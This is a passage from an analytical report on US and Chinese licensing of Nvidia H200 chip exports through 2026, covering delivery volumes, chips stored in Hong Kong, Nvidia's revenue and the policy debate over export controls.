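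TechRepublic also lists the certifications that the January rule requires as an obstacle. They were less of an obstacle by May, because the companies with licences had already got past the hardest part of the process.

The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* multiplies ten buyers by 75,000 chips each to get a theoretical maximum of 750,000. The licences covered fewer. Congressional records released in November put H200 approvals up to May at nearly 580,000. Some buyers may have received fewer than 75,000, and the count of ten may have included distributors, whose chips would go to the same customers.

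Trump was travelling to Beijing that week for a summit with Xi, and Huang joined the delegation at the last minute. The Next Web expected Huang to ask Beijing to allow imports of the chips that Washington had already licensed. If he did, the request had little effect over the next two months.

### July: "very few" chips

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Shipments had begun, but Kessler put the number at "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) notes that the statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

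Kessler had a motive to understate the exports, because members of both parties were attacking his department's record on China. But his agency issues the licences, and he had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, which members could compare with his testimony. His account is also consistent with what Reuters' sources said in May.

On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported that the United States had recently approved a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. The government was still approving new buyers, so the shortage of deliveries had little to do with a lack of American licences.

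US permission to buy was still uncertain for some companies. Reuters had reported in June that the Commerce Department was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A listing would bar DeepSeek from buying H200s, so if relations worsened, it could lose its eligibility without any change in its own conduct.

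Beijing was meanwhile working out a smaller allowance. C-Level's *Nvidia aguarda liberação da China para enviar 600 mil chips ao país* (2026), a Reuters story in Portuguese, cites a July report by The Information that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they might be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 H200s. In January Beijing had provisionally approved more than twice as many for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone.

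### August: first deliveries to the mainland

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 19 August, according to two people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, calls this the first meaningful movement of the chips into mainland China. China's planning agency, the NDRC, was deciding on each purchase separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes these decisions as import licences, which makes them the Chinese counterpart of BIS's case-by-case review.

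Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers the week before that they could resume ordering. That suggests a second pause in orders after March, this time because of Beijing's guidance.

Beijing loosened its block only slightly. It wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips off the mainland, and regulators directed buyers to Hong Kong. US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, but the city is a separate customs territory. A company could therefore use its US licence there without importing chips into the mainland. Singapore and Malaysia were not easy alternatives, because the January policy did not extend to Chinese companies' sites abroad.

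Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run the licensed chips. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts before cooling and networking. Permission to store H200s in Hong Kong was therefore much less useful to a company short of computing power than permission to install them on the mainland.

The *Financial Times* put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, while Reuters had reported 75,000 in May. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS authorised 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. The congressional records therefore do not support either number as a limit for every company.

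| Reported in 2026 | Government | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| January | China | Over 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together |
| May | United States | Up to 75,000 for each approved customer |
| July | China | Possibly under 200,000 for all companies |
| August | United States | Up to 100,000 for each company |
| November | United States | 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, possibly including AMD chips |

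The May figure fits the records better. Alibaba's allowance is exactly 75,000 and Tencent's is twice that, which is what a limit of 75,000 per licence would produce if two Tencent companies each had one. The 100,000 figure may reflect licences that BIS issued after May, or the newspaper's sources may have been rounding. Under either limit, a delivery of 10,000 was about a tenth of what Washington would have let a company buy.

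### October: three million graphics cards

On 20 October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a different Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Jornal 24 Horas' *Gigantes chinesas fazem pedido bilionário de GPUs da Nvidia* (2026), a Brazilian summary, describes it as a graphics card mainly for workstations that is powerful enough to be useful in AI data centres. The list price is around $11,700 a card, less than half what Nvidia was asking for an H200.

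The card probably needs no export licence. C-Level's version of a later Reuters story calls it less powerful than the H200 and compliant with export rules. Reuters most likely meant that the card was below the licensing limits, because it was contrasting the card with the H200, which complied by having a licence. Jornal 24 Horas says only that the card "possibly" escapes trade restrictions. Neither report gives the card's TPP, which would help to settle the question.

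If so, buyers avoided the American terms that had made an H200 order risky. They did not have to wait for an interagency review or give Washington a list of their remote users. They also avoided the 25% tariff. The three companies ordered cards worth about two-thirds as much as the $54 billion of H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly wanted in December.

This supports the view that licensing had discouraged orders, but the two products differ in other ways. Neither account of the orders mentions a Chinese limit on the card, so the buyers may have been responding as much to Beijing's greater tolerance of it as to the absence of American conditions. The card is also less powerful, so it competes less directly with the chips China most wants to develop.

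The three companies may also have ordered more cards than they needed, as some buyers may have done with the H200. Their orders exceeded the number Nvidia planned to make worldwide in the year, and Reuters' sources said there was no guarantee that Nvidia could fill them all at once. The reports do not specify whether the orders were binding.

### November: 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which reports the figure, attributes the delay to Beijing's refusal to approve large-scale imports. Nvidia, its largest Chinese customers, and the Chinese ministry and planning agency involved did not answer Reuters' questions.

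One source told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. In August, the *Financial Times* had reported the same number for ByteDance and Tencent, so Beijing seems to have extended the first allotment to a few more companies without giving anyone a second. Three people said that small quantities had also moved through intermediaries and indirect routes.

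If Kessler was right that hardly any H200s had reached Hong Kong or the mainland by mid-July, nearly all of the 600,000 in Hong Kong arrived in under four months. They may have come from the 500,000 or so that Nvidia was reportedly holding in August, mostly for Chinese customers. The total is also close to the 579,868 that Washington had licensed by May, according to Mark (2026), *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, a post on a financial blog. Nvidia may have moved nearly every chip it had a licence for as close to its customers as Beijing would allow. Later approvals would account for the rest of the 600,000.

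Most of the chips in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia. In the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, equivalent to only about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. If customers had paid for the rest on the terms that Reuters' sources described in January, Nvidia should have reported far more revenue. Nvidia itself seems to have borne most of the cost of Beijing's refusal, which makes its denial of those terms more believable.

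The 25% tariff, which Nvidia cannot reclaim, may have added to its costs. If the 600,000 chips took the route that the licences require, at a declared value of $21,600 each ($27,000 after tariff), the duty would have been about $3.2 billion, whether or not anyone bought them. This is a rough estimate because Nvidia has not published the declared value.

Chinese buyers still wanted H200s. At the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, one source told Reuters. That was around three times the price a year earlier. It was also more than $110,000 a chip, including a share of the rest of the server, or about four times Nvidia's own price. Beijing's limits were not the only reason for the increase, because a worldwide memory shortage had made graphics hardware more expensive generally. Still, mainland buyers were paying these prices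 while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in Hong Kong.

### The rule on data centres abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. In May, BIS issued guidance on a possible loophole through which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have obtained Blackwell chips, and Republicans criticised Kessler at the July hearing for not closing it firmly. On 16 November, the Commerce Department released a rule that restricted data centres serving Chinese customers, whoever owned them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as a large increase in scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

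The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China. Power is significant if its combined TPP exceeds 12 million. The threshold is therefore:

number of chips × TPP of each chip > 12,000,000

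An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the threshold. Blackwell's B200 has a TPP of 36,000 at 8 bits, so 334 are enough. Either cluster is small for companies that had wanted H200s by the hundred thousand. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its Chinese business among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence before giving Chinese companies access above the threshold. Data centres already serving Chinese customers at that level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. It exempts American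 companies' operations in those countries if exporters report the sales.

BIS put the rule into effect before inviting comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". An operator that had rented chips to Chinese companies, believing this was legal, now had reason to doubt it.

The rule did not change Beijing's refusal to admit the licensed H200, although losing access to Blackwell chips abroad should in principle have made the H200 more attractive to Chinese companies. The day after Commerce released the rule, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200.

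### Huang's resignation and the end of shipments

Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board made Colette Kress, the finance chief, interim chief executive. NVIDIA's announcement gives no reason, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that he stepped down as he faced allegations of extramarital affairs with an alleged Chinese spy and two Nvidia employees. The H200 sales lost their most prominent advocate, who had spent months lobbying Washington to permit them.

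On 17 November Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". The company had no current plans for more shipments and left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

Beijing's restrictions are the most likely reason Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China. Nvidia had no commercial reason to send more while some 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. American licensing is a poor explanation because the company still had Washington's permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story.

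US politics may have contributed. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links the announcement to greater scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales after the revelations about Huang. According to Deccan Chronicle, Harvey Jones, whom the board had just appointed as its first chair, said directors recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". That could refer to either the US or the Chinese government. No source reports that the board stopped the shipments because of the scandal. The announcement came five days after the resignation, but that is weak evidence of a connection because the stock had been building up for months.

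### How readily Washington had approved the sales

Two days after Kress spoke, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records of BIS's approvals. Inquisitr notes that it was not immediately clear how many of the 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips had arrived. The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and Reuters reports that all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law, so being on the list does not prove that BIS ignored a warning in every case.

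The records show that Washington had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, so it was still limiting the trade. But Kessler reportedly pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, though The Information dates this only to "recent months". The pressure suggests that he did not want American reviews to hold up the trade, which fits the growing number of licensed buyers between February and July. It could also have led staff to skip checks, even if he did not tell them to, because the agency had few people to investigate customers in China.

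The approvals remained under investigation in December. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that from 1 to 3 December, House members held private interviews about the H200 and H20 shipments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, would face more questions in 2027.

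## The effect on Nvidia's China revenue

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the only substantial sum it has reported from the H200 licences. These sales made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. Chinese companies had wanted many more chips, but Nvidia's total revenue doubled in a year with very few sales to them, so it is hard to say how much the company lost.

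### How Nvidia defines China revenue

Nvidia's published revenue figure for China, including Hong Kong, is a poor guide to chip exports. According to *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, this revenue rose from $12.3 billion in fiscal 2024 to $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025, then fell to $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026. China's share of total revenue fell from 19% in fiscal 2025 to 9% in fiscal 2026, mainly because sales elsewhere grew fast.

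The figure covers customers with headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. Nvidia adopted this definition in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and recalculated the earlier years. Before that, it used billing location, the country where it sent the invoice, so if a Chinese company had a subsidiary in Singapore pay for its chips, the sale would count as Singapore's.

The new definition has a weakness too, because it assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. If ByteDance buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the manufacturer is Nvidia's customer and the revenue counts as Taiwan's. Taiwan's figure for fiscal 2026 was $42.3 billion, more than twice China's. But chips that ByteDance buys directly for a data centre in Malaysia count as China revenue,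 although they never enter China.

Nvidia's H20 sales to China in fiscal 2026 came to about $4.7 billion, so roughly $15 billion of that year's China revenue must have come from other sales, such as gaming graphics cards or chips for Chinese companies' foreign data centres. China revenue could rise or fall by billions of dollars even if Nvidia shipped no H200s to China.

### Sales quarter by quarter

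Sales of the restricted chips are a better measure. They also avoid a break in Nvidia's quarterly country figures, which used the old definition until mid-2025 and the new one afterwards.

| Quarter ended | Nvidia's total revenue | H20 or H200 sales to China | China data-centre chips in the next quarter's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion (H20) | About $8 billion of H20 sales removed |
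| 27 July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None | No H20 sales |
| 26 October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $50 million (H20) | None |
| 25 January 2026 | $68.1 billion | About $10 million (H20) | None |
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | No H200s delivered by mid-May, according to Reuters | None |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | "Minimal" H200 exports by mid-July, according to BIS | None |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion (licensed Hopper products) | None |

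The $50 million figure comes from VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. The $10 million is the difference between that figure and the roughly $60 million Nvidia had earned under its H20 licences by late January.

The H20 rows show that licences had failed to produce large orders once before. In August 2025, finance chief Colette Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received H20 licences in recent weeks, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Three months later she said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", according to Climateer Invest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. The H200 brought in $2.4 billion in one quarter, about forty times what Nvidia had earned under the H20 licences by January.

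### Forecasts that left China out

Nvidia was already leaving China out of its forecasts before the H200 decision. Its August 2025 forecast of about $54 billion for the next quarter included no H20 sales to China. According to S&P Global (2025), this disappointed investors because some analysts had expected more than $56 billion. Longport reported that Nvidia's November 2025 forecast of $65 billion assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

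In February 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the following quarter on the same assumption. It had already made this assumption before Trump approved the H200, so the forecast is not evidence for the *Financial Times* report, published three weeks earlier, that Chinese customers were withholding orders.

Nvidia's shares were little changed in after-hours trading that day, according to Bloomberg. Investors had already seen one forecast without China revenue, so they had little reason to be disappointed by another. Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue at the same time, however, so it is hard to tell from the share price how much investors cared about the H200.

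Nvidia may still sell to China when it leaves the country out of a forecast. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to October, give or take 2%, again assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Revenue beat that forecast by $7.8 billion, and almost a third of the difference came from $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products sold to China. Nvidia would have exceeded the top of its range even without those sales.

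Nvidia's written forecast of 17 November again assumed no Hopper sales to China. The company expected revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, for a quarter with an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing. Kress also said the forecast excluded these sales on the earnings call where she announced the end of Hopper shipments to China, according to AsiaOne. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports the halt and the exclusion together, which makes them look like one decision, although only the halt was new.

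That morning Nvidia had also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee will include independent directors, outside advisers and lawyers, according to East Money's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), which carries a partial Chinese translation of the call. Kress did not connect the committee to the halt.

It is unclear whether the forecast also leaves out the RTX PRO 5500, the graphics card that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered in October. If Nvidia does not count the card as a data-centre computing product, the forecast may include some of those sales. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list prices, while all of Nvidia's revenue outside data centres came to $8.2 billion in the quarter to October. Even partial delivery could bring in more than the H200 did.

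### What the chips would be worth

The table gives rough values for the chip quantities in the news, based on Nvidia's reported price of about $27,000 a chip. The last column compares these values with about $424 billion, Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 plus its forecast for the fourth.

| Quantity | Number of H200s | Value | Share of expected fiscal 2027 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
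| Licensed Hopper sales, quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion | 0.6% |
| Beijing's reported approvals, January 2026 | 400,000 | $10.8 billion | 2.5% |
| Chips in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | 600,000 | $16.2 billion | 3.8% |
| Chinese demand, December 2025 | 2 million | $54 billion | 12.7% |

The price is the least reliable figure in these calculations, because it was only indicative and dates from December 2025. Nvidia may have charged more during the memory shortage later in 2026. At $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 69,000 H200s. "Licensed Hopper data centre products" could also include H20s, or boards and networking equipment sold with the chips.

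Reports of deliveries offer a partial check. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. If there were five of them, they received 50,000 chips, which leaves about 39,000 of the 89,000 unexplained. Smaller buyers may have received the rest, or some customers may have bought chips and left them in Hong Kong. A higher average price would shrink the gap, but the price would have to reach $48,000 a chip to close the gap entirely.

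### Why the stored chips brought in so little

Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia. The company can record revenue only once a customer takes control of the goods, so moving its own chips to a warehouse there did not count as a sale.

The November forecast supports this explanation, because Nvidia included no revenue from the Hong Kong chips. If customers had committed to take them and were only waiting for delivery, Nvidia could have expected up to $16 billion of revenue as Beijing let the chips in.

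Kress's announcement did not settle what would happen to this inventory. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips already counted as exported to China, and Nvidia could still sell them if the Chinese government changed its position.

### No sign yet of an H200 write-down

In the quarter after it took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025).

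Nvidia's results up to October 2026 show no sign of a comparable charge for the H200. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has been about 75%. If the H200 earned a similar margin, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $4 billion to make. Writing all of them off in the October quarter would have lowered the gross margin by about 3.5 percentage points, but the margin fell by only 0.2 points. The US import duty could add billions to the eventual loss.

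A write-down of the stored chips probably does not explain most of the decline Nvidia expects in its margin. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. On revenue of $130 billion, that is a drop of roughly $4 billion to $5 billion, which is close to the cost of the stored chips. But a single write-down would not hold the margin down for another year, and Nvidia expects a margin of only 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, according to East Money's account of the call.

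Nvidia could probably sell the stored H200s elsewhere if China refused them, though it would have to move them out of Hong Kong and would not get the duty back. Kress told analysts that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, and that all the big cloud companies were using their Nvidia chips at full capacity.

Nvidia's company-wide inventory figures are too broad to settle the question. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists total inventories of $25.8 billion on 26 April 2026, up from $21.4 billion three months earlier. Stock that cost $4 billion would have been about a sixth of the April total, but Nvidia was also building up supplies for much larger product launches.

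### A $50 billion market?

In November 2025 Jensen Huang estimated the Chinese market for data-centre products more competitive than the H20 at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. The following month TechInsights estimated demand at $40 billion to $50 billion. The 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly wanted would have cost $54 billion.

These figures agree fairly well, but they all estimate what Chinese companies might buy if neither government restricted sales. TechInsights calls its figure "unconstrained". Beijing was never likely to allow purchases on that scale while it was promoting domestic chips, and Washington's volume cap would have allowed about a million H200s in total. Huang also had a reason to favour a large number, because he was lobbying for access to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice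 to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The main argument against a $50 billion loss is that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone. TechInsights wrote that new Chinese demand would compete directly with existing customers for scarce supply. On that view, each chip that Nvidia does not make for China frees capacity for another customer, and the loss is much smaller than the missing sales:

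net loss = profit on the lost Chinese sales − profit on other sales made with the same capacity

The 25% tariff makes selling outside China more attractive. If the $27,000 price includes the duty, Nvidia keeps $21,600 from a sale to China but the full $27,000 from a chip it ships directly to France. It would receive as much from selling 800,000 chips elsewhere as from selling a million to China. TechInsights thought the shortage might instead let Nvidia raise its prices enough to offset the tariff.

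The January licensing rule's protections for American customers also limited how much Nvidia could sell in China. As long as American customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, the company could not lawfully have used the same capacity to build a large Chinese business.

However, electricity and financing limit sales elsewhere as well as chip supply, according to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call. A year later, Nvidia was giving priority to customers with buildings and money ready, according to East Money. If an American company has nowhere to plug in more chips, Nvidia cannot sell it the capacity that China did not use. Some Chinese sales would then have added to Nvidia's total revenue.

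The capacity argument also does not apply to chips Nvidia had already made. It had about 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, worth $18.9 billion at the reported price. Only the other 1.3 million that Chinese companies wanted, worth about $35 billion, would have needed new production. Nvidia could use the capacity for those chips to make other products, but it needed another buyer for the chips in stock.

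Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion in a year, which shows that the company could grow quickly with very little revenue from China. It might have grown faster with more Chinese sales, so the increase doesn't show how much Nvidia lost. A loss of $50 billion a year would be about 12% of expected fiscal 2027 revenue. The actual loss was probably far smaller, because Beijing's limits alone ruled out most of those sales and Nvidia could redirect much of the capacity.

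### Did Nvidia move production to newer chips?

According to reports in March, Nvidia was moving production from the H200 to Vera Rubin, its next generation. Huang said the same month that Nvidia was restarting H200 production. Both accounts can be true, because Nvidia may have cut production for lack of orders and then restarted it when orders came. Neither account included the number of chips.

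Later results confirm that Nvidia moved towards Rubin, but they don't show where the capacity came from. Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, Kress said in November, about eight times the licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). They reached $390 billion by October. Given such large increases, Nvidia would have been expanding production of newer chips whatever happened to the H200.

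H200 production capacity is not fully interchangeable with capacity for Nvidia's newer chips. TechInsights identifies three possible bottlenecks for the H200: wafers made with TSMC's N4 process, advanced packaging, and HBM3E, a type of fast memory. Blackwell chips use a process closely related to N4, but Rubin uses a newer one. H200 wafer capacity would therefore be easier to switch to Blackwell than to Rubin, although the reports focus on Rubin.

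Nvidia may not have needed to make many new H200s for China. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and the roughly 89,000 it sold in the October quarter add up to about 689,000, just under the 700,000 it had in stock the previous December. The match may be a coincidence, since about 100,000 of the chips in stock were GH200s and Nvidia was probably also selling H200s to other countries. But it suggests that the restarted production was modest, and that Nvidia gave up little capacity to supply China, which then turned most of the chips away.

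## The dispute over whether licensing uncertainty defeats its own purpose

Washington approved H200 sales partly to earn money and partly to keep Chinese companies on American chips. Critics argue that it undermined both aims by leaving the licence terms unsettled, losing sales and revenue and pushing buyers towards Chinese chips.

There is fair evidence that unsettled licensing terms held back orders, since many customers ordered in March, within weeks of Nvidia's first licence, although Beijing's limits also held them back. How much money the delay cost is much less clear, as is whether companies that went without H200s bought Chinese chips instead. Lost sales would mean the licensing policy had failed only if Washington wanted Nvidia to make those sales.

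Most commentators argue about whether the United States should sell the H200 at all, and few discuss how long it took to settle the terms. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closest to claiming that licensing uncertainty defeats its own purpose. In the council's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, she argues that swings in US policy speed up China's drive for self-reliance and weaken Washington's future leverage. She is concerned that Washington might reverse itself, which a buyer can fear even when the licence terms are clear.

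Chinese state media also blamed American instability. In late February, *China Daily*'s Ma said Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast because of regulatory uncertainty, though Nvidia had been leaving it out since the previous year. In August, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* publicised research that seemed to show the controls harming the interests they were supposed to protect, according to Sputnik Brasil's *EUA veem controles de exportação tornando empresas chinesas 'menos indispensáveis', diz mídia* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the Russian and Chinese governments both want the controls removed.

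### Denial, dependence and revenue

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the US had not yet decided what export controls should ultimately achieve. Officials and their supporters have given at least three answers.

The oldest purpose of the controls is to deny China computing power. Chris McGuire, the most persistent critic of the sales at the Council on Foreign Relations, explained the reasoning at a briefing the day after Trump's announcement, published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He thinks China equals or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms, electricity and applications, which leaves hardware as the one big American advantage.

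Another aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Wang and Delach call the administration's version "strategic obsolescence", in which the United States sells China powerful but dated chips and keeps the best for itself. The remaining aim is to raise revenue for Nvidia and, through the 25% charge, for the government.

The same delay can help with denial while it hurts dependence and revenue.

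| | Denying computing power | Keeping developers dependent | Raising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled refusal | Most effective | Developers must look elsewhere | None |
| Unsettled terms | Effective while orders wait | Buyers start making other plans | Delayed, perhaps lost |
| Settled licences | Gives China the chips | Most effective, if Beijing allows purchases | Highest, if Beijing allows purchases |

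The delay in February was probably a by-product of the disagreement between Commerce and the State Department rather than a strategy. That disagreement continued after the first licences. In November, Vieira (2026) still described open war inside the US government over selling these chips to China in *Em meio aos escândalos de Jensen Huang, há uma guerra declarada*.

McGuire estimates in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a million H200s would increase the AI computing power China installed in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on domestic chips alone. That implies domestic production equivalent to about 400,000 H200s (1,000,000 ÷ 2.5), so every 100,000 H200s would add 25% to the domestic total.

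| Quantity | Number of H200s | Increase over domestic chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling under the US volume cap | 1 million | 250% |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 150% |
| Beijing's reported approvals, January 2026 | 400,000 | 100% |
| Licensed sales, quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000 | 22% |

The estimate dates from January and leaves out other Nvidia products and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese factories may also have done better or worse than McGuire expected. Still, the gap between the first row and the last is very large. Judged only by whether it kept chips from China, the H200 policy had a good first year, though mostly because Beijing blocked them.

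The 25% duty is due even if no Chinese company ever takes the chips, so Washington may have collected more revenue on the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong (roughly $3.2 billion) than Nvidia reported in licensed sales ($2.4 billion).

### The case for selling, and selling quickly

*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* is the most developed argument for the exports. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington technology-policy think tank that published it, argues that a ban on Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers, because they no longer have to compete with Nvidia and their customers have to help them fill the gap. It says that if sales are allowed, money that would have gone to Huawei pays for Nvidia's next generation of chips instead.

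The software argument is the most relevant to delay. Nvidia's CUDA supports the programming frameworks that most AI developers use, such as PyTorch, while Huawei's CANN natively supports Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. ITIF warns that developers who switch may not want to switch back. If so, even a short interruption could do lasting damage, because a company that spends the spring rewriting its software for Huawei chips has less reason to buy Nvidia's in the summer, even if the licence terms are good by then.

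The H20 case complicates this argument because, by ITIF's own account, Beijing banned its companies from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, a month after Washington reopened sales. ITIF answers that Washington should have used trade talks to get American chipmakers into the Chinese market instead of asking for a cut of their revenue. That would have dealt with the bigger obstacle, Beijing's ban, but Beijing would have had to agree.

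ITIF also opposes the 25% charge, arguing that the United States should not tax its chipmakers while China subsidises its own. Raising revenue this way conflicts with the aim of keeping China dependent on American chips, since anything that makes Nvidia's chips more expensive or scarcer in China helps Huawei. The price probably put off few buyers, given what mainland companies were paying by late October. Routing the chips through the United States did more harm because it raised fears of tampering.

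ITIF's claim that China doesn't need the H200 is hard to fit with its other points. It bases the claim on China having about a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, against 44% for the United States, and a surplus of computing power. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70%. The two American figures probably measure different things, since a building full of old servers counts as capacity but does little for a company training a large model. China could have a surplus of old servers alongside the "strong demand" for H200s that ITIF also reports. In that case China does need the chips, and selling them helps its AI industry more than ITIF allows.

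David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the competitive case more bluntly in the interview quoted in TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. By selling China "not the best but lagging chips", he said, "you can take market share away from Huawei". Huawei was a serious competitor. ITIF cites its plans for the Atlas 950, a system that connects 8,192 chips to get 6.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's forthcoming NVL144. On this reasoning, the H200 needs to reach China quickly, because Huawei's customers have no alternative until it does.

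Sacks himself raised the main objection in the same interview, saying that the Chinese government had "figured that out" and was keeping the chips out to protect Huawei. Michael Horowitz, who also spoke at the Council's briefing, was harsher, saying that attempts to flood the Chinese market and drive out domestic investment had failed in every other product category for twenty to thirty years. Apple's long success in China shows that "every" is too strong, but Horowitz is right that Beijing has often kept its favoured companies alive through such competition.

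The policy might have sped up the competition it was meant to slow. Counterpoint Research expected the H200's arrival to make Beijing push Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Hygon harder to close the gap. If both selling and refusing to sell move China towards its own chips, the choice matters less than either side thinks.

MERICS, unlike ITIF and Sacks, writes about uncertainty itself. It observed in early 2026 that "the general uncertainty is benefitting Chinese chipmakers", as smaller companies with less pressing needs moved to domestic suppliers. This is the most direct support for the claim from an analyst outside either government, but MERICS gives no sales figures. It also finds ambiguity in both Washington and Beijing, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from each government's indecision.

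### The case for withholding chips

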